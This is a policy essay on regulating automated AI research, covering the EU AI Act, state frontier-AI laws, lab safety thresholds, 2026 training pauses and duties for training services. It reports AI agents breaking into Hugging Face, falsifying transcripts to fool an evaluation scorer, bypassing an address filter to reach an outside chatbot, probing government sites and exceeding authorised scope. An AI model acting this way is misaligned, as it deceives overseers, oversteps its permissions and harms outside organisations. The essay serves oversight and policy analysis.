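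The EU also regulates AI by its use, and those rules can apply to customers of any size. From 2 December 2027, systems for recruiting and managing staff will have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The high-risk list also includes credit checks and some kinds of insurance. It doesn't include reading supplier contracts, but an AutoScientist user who turned a personnel model into a tool for ranking job applicants would probably be covered.

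Draft guidance summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) treats a system as intended for high-risk purposes if its provider presents it as broadly useful without excluding those purposes. A vendor that sells a finished "HR assistant" should therefore decide, before advertising it, whether to rule out its use in recruitment.

### Models that a laboratory keeps for itself

It is unclear whether Europe's AI Act covers a model that a laboratory uses to speed up its research but never releases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But the guidelines treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. An unreleased model that writes the training code for the next Claude or GPT arguably fits both descriptions. Andrš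 (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house.

The three states deal with internal use directly. In California, a large frontier developer has to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks. The law doesn't require these summaries to include the figures most relevant to automated research, such as how many agents are running, how much work they lead, or how many of their actions a monitor blocks, so the state may not be able to compare summaries from two developers that both comply fully.

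New York's version, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allows a different schedule only if the state agrees. It also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so public embarrassment may be the stronger deterrent. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

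All three laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, but they define the term narrowly. Most kinds of incident count only if they involve death, injury, or a catastrophe with at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No such harm is required when a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

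OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without causing any reported injury, so whether such an attack must be reported would depend on that exception. The agents falsified some of their transcripts, but they did so to fool a scorer during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the evaluation was "designed to elicit" the deception. A clearer rule would require a report whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

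Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the yearly audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from holding financial interests in each other and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. It also gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the developer to publish the audit report with redactions.

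The audit mainly checks whether a laboratory follows its own published plan. If the plan sets a weak threshold for automated research, a laboratory that follows it can still pass. But auditors would at least discover violations, which outsiders can rarely detect today.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Its AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. A startup that lets agents collect its data might struggle to write such a summary unless it told them to keep records from the start.

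### Company thresholds for automated research

The three largest Western laboratories have each defined a point at which automated research calls for stronger precautions. The definitions below from OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from their 2025 frameworks. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

| | What triggers the threshold | Main promise |
|---|---|---|
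| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause | Published risk reports and safety roadmaps |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025), "High" | The equivalent of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
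| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and at a higher level, AI that can replace any team improving AI at similar cost | Stronger security and a safety review, including before large-scale internal use |

These thresholds are far apart. A laboratory that used to need six months for each generation of models would reach Anthropic's twofold threshold by finishing one in three months, but would have to finish one in about five weeks to meet the speed test in OpenAI's Critical level. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has increased by a factor of 1.9, which is close to Anthropic's threshold and less than halfway to OpenAI's, even allowing for different baselines. DeepMind's lower level sets no fixed multiple, which leaves more to the company's judgment.

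The speed tests also produce results late, because a laboratory can confirm a sustained doubling only after several months of doubled progress. By then, the faster models are already in use. Anthropic partly avoids this by also counting expected progress. OpenAI's definition of a capable research agent could also give earlier warning, but someone has to decide when an agent meets it.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, the revised policy drops that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A sensible argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones reach the frontier first. But competition is most intense when no laboratory is far ahead, so the new condition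 removes the promise when a company would be most tempted to break it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A customer or government that relies on either company's policy therefore also has to consider what that company's rivals are doing.

### The training pauses of 2026

Laboratories paused some training in 2026 after agents misbehaved. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant for deployment of its latest models. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

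On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a second, broader pause, covering all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

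The August pauses ended after a few weeks. OpenAI set no end date for the September pause, but said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also decides whether it has met that condition.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading laboratory can stop expensive work at short notice, which some people had doubted. They are weaker evidence that it would stop because research was going too fast, because a doubling of research speed looks like success from inside the company, while a break-in is embarrassing and easy to recognise.

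### Whether the whole industry should slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to the news agency ANI.

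Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety. It also points out that Europe had already put much of what he asks for into law. That is fair with regard to evaluations, which Europe requires for the largest models, but the AI Act doesn't limit how fast laboratories may improve their models.

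An antitrust waiver for safety could also cover agreements that serve the laboratories' commercial interests. If four laboratories agree to delay their next models by six months, they reduce the risk but also spare each other six months of competition. A narrow waiver could let them share test results and agree on safeguards, but require a public body to approve any limit on training. The limit would have to define training, because a laboratory could otherwise keep improving an existing model through post-training and claim that it hadn't started a new one.

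Opponents doubt that a general slowdown is needed. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that individual companies could handle the problem themselves, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump said the United States wouldn't slow down. Their position is stronger if the risks come mostly from particular models, because a company can hold back a model it finds unsafe. But one company's delay doesn't slow research at the others, so the position is weaker if the danger comes from the speed of research itself.

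On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that publishes nothing faces no penalty. It could still be useful if companies let auditors examine how their agents do research. The signatories are large companies, so the accord does not cover a startup that uses agents to catch up with them.

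### Who should be able to build models

Mirendil and Adaption argue that too few people can develop AI. Mirendil describes a future in which one person can do what used to need a team, and a team can do what used to need an institution. Adaption's Hooker emphasises who gets to take part, arguing that a hospital with unusual patients, for example, shouldn't have to wait until a large laboratory finds its problem profitable.

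Other people worry about the same change because, if many more groups can develop strong models, one of them is more likely to be careless or malicious, and a regulator can't watch thousands of developers as closely as it can watch five. A pacing agreement would also become harder to maintain. If each developer independently has a 2% chance per year of ignoring an agreed limit, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10% with 5 developers and about 64% with 50.

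Much of the disagreement arises because that calculation treats every developer as equally dangerous. A law firm with a fine-tuned contract model can't start a research race, but a startup with agents that pretrain competitive models might, if better models turn out to speed up research enough. It therefore makes sense to treat access to the two kinds of tool separately. The case for wide access is strongest for fine-tuning tools, because many users benefit and the starting model is already public. Tools for large-scale pretraining have fewer potential users, and each needs enough computing power that a cloud company would notice.

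Wider access may also spread power less than its supporters hope. An organisation that no longer needs a training team still needs GPUs and often a large laboratory's model to run the agents. Agents can let many more groups train models while the same few companies supply the computing and set its price.

Some safety rules could concentrate power further. Illinois requires audits of laboratories with $500 million in revenue. If every fine-tuning service had to pay for the same kind of audit, the smaller ones would close and their customers would go to the laboratories. Rules for these services therefore need to be cheap enough for small sellers to follow.

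### Rules that would fit this market

The simplest improvement would be to make the states' internal-use summaries comparable. A regulator could ask each laboratory for the same few numbers every quarter: how many agents work on research, how often a monitor blocks an agent, how many training runs start without a person's approval, and how long people take to respond to an alarm. Several already appear in the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish voluntarily. The numbers would show a trend even if nobody agreed on what level was dangerous.

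Using one of these numbers as a legal limit would be a mistake. If a law applied extra duties once AI led 50% of a laboratory's research, the laboratory could have a person approve each task with one click and report that people led the research. A number that only triggers an outside inspection is harder to exploit, because the inspector can see how little the person does.

Outside evaluators could do that inspection, and Amodei's proposal and the Illinois audit would complement each other. An evaluator who works inside a laboratory can study unreleased models and learn how the agents are used, but depends on the laboratory for access. It is harder for a laboratory to exclude an auditor with legal rights, though the auditor may spend most of the year on documents. OpenAI and Anthropic both placed limits on METR's reports, so a sensible arrangement would let the evaluator report serious concerns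 to the state without the laboratory's approval.

Training services need different duties. Contracts already impose some limits, but mostly for commercial reasons. The large laboratories' usual ban on developing competing models, for example, protects their business whether or not the competing model is safe. Open-weight licences can include safety terms, and the Commission accepts reasonable restrictions on dangerous uses even in a licence it treats as open-source. But the developer of a downloaded model has little chance of discovering that somebody has broken those terms. The company that runs the training job is better placed to check.

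A duty to test for lost safeguards would cost very little. Generating text takes about 2 × *P* operations per token, so asking the 30-billion-parameter model 300 harmful questions before fine-tuning and 300 afterwards, with answers of 500 tokens, takes about

600 × 500 × 2 × (30 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

That is about a third of 1% of the computing used for training. Grading the answers would add to this, and generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but the test would still take little enough computing to run on every finished model. The vendor could give the customer both scores and the win rate. If the attack success rate rose from 1% to 20%, the contract company could decide whether that mattered for a model that only its own staff would use, while a hospital planning a public chatbot would want to fix the problem before release.

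Screening for deliberate misuse is harder. Suppose a service runs 100,000 jobs a year, 10 of them malicious, and an automatic filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Staff would review about 1,000 innocent jobs and 9 malicious ones. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 170 hours a year, which a company of any size could manage. The reviewers could still miss a malicious job, so testing the finished model is a useful second check.

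Services that run agents should also have to restrict what the agents can access and keep logs of what they do. For an ordinary fine-tuning job, an agent needs the customer's data, a starting model and perhaps a few approved datasets. It rarely needs the open internet or permission to create accounts. If something goes wrong, the customer or a regulator could use the logs to see what the agent did. Customer data in the logs would need protection, since a record of every prompt could include contracts that the customer wanted to keep private.

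Checking customers' identities makes more sense for large jobs than for small ones. Requiring proof of identity for a $7.50 job would annoy thousands of legitimate users, and a determined attacker could rent a GPU elsewhere. Jobs that cost $1 million are rare enough for the vendor to ask who the customer is and what the model will do. The vendor would have to add up related jobs, or a customer could split a large run into smaller ones to avoid the check.

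None of these duties would apply to someone who runs open software such as autoresearch on their own machines. Duties on commercial services would still cover people who lack the skill or equipment to do the work themselves, the people whom automated training tools are meant to serve.
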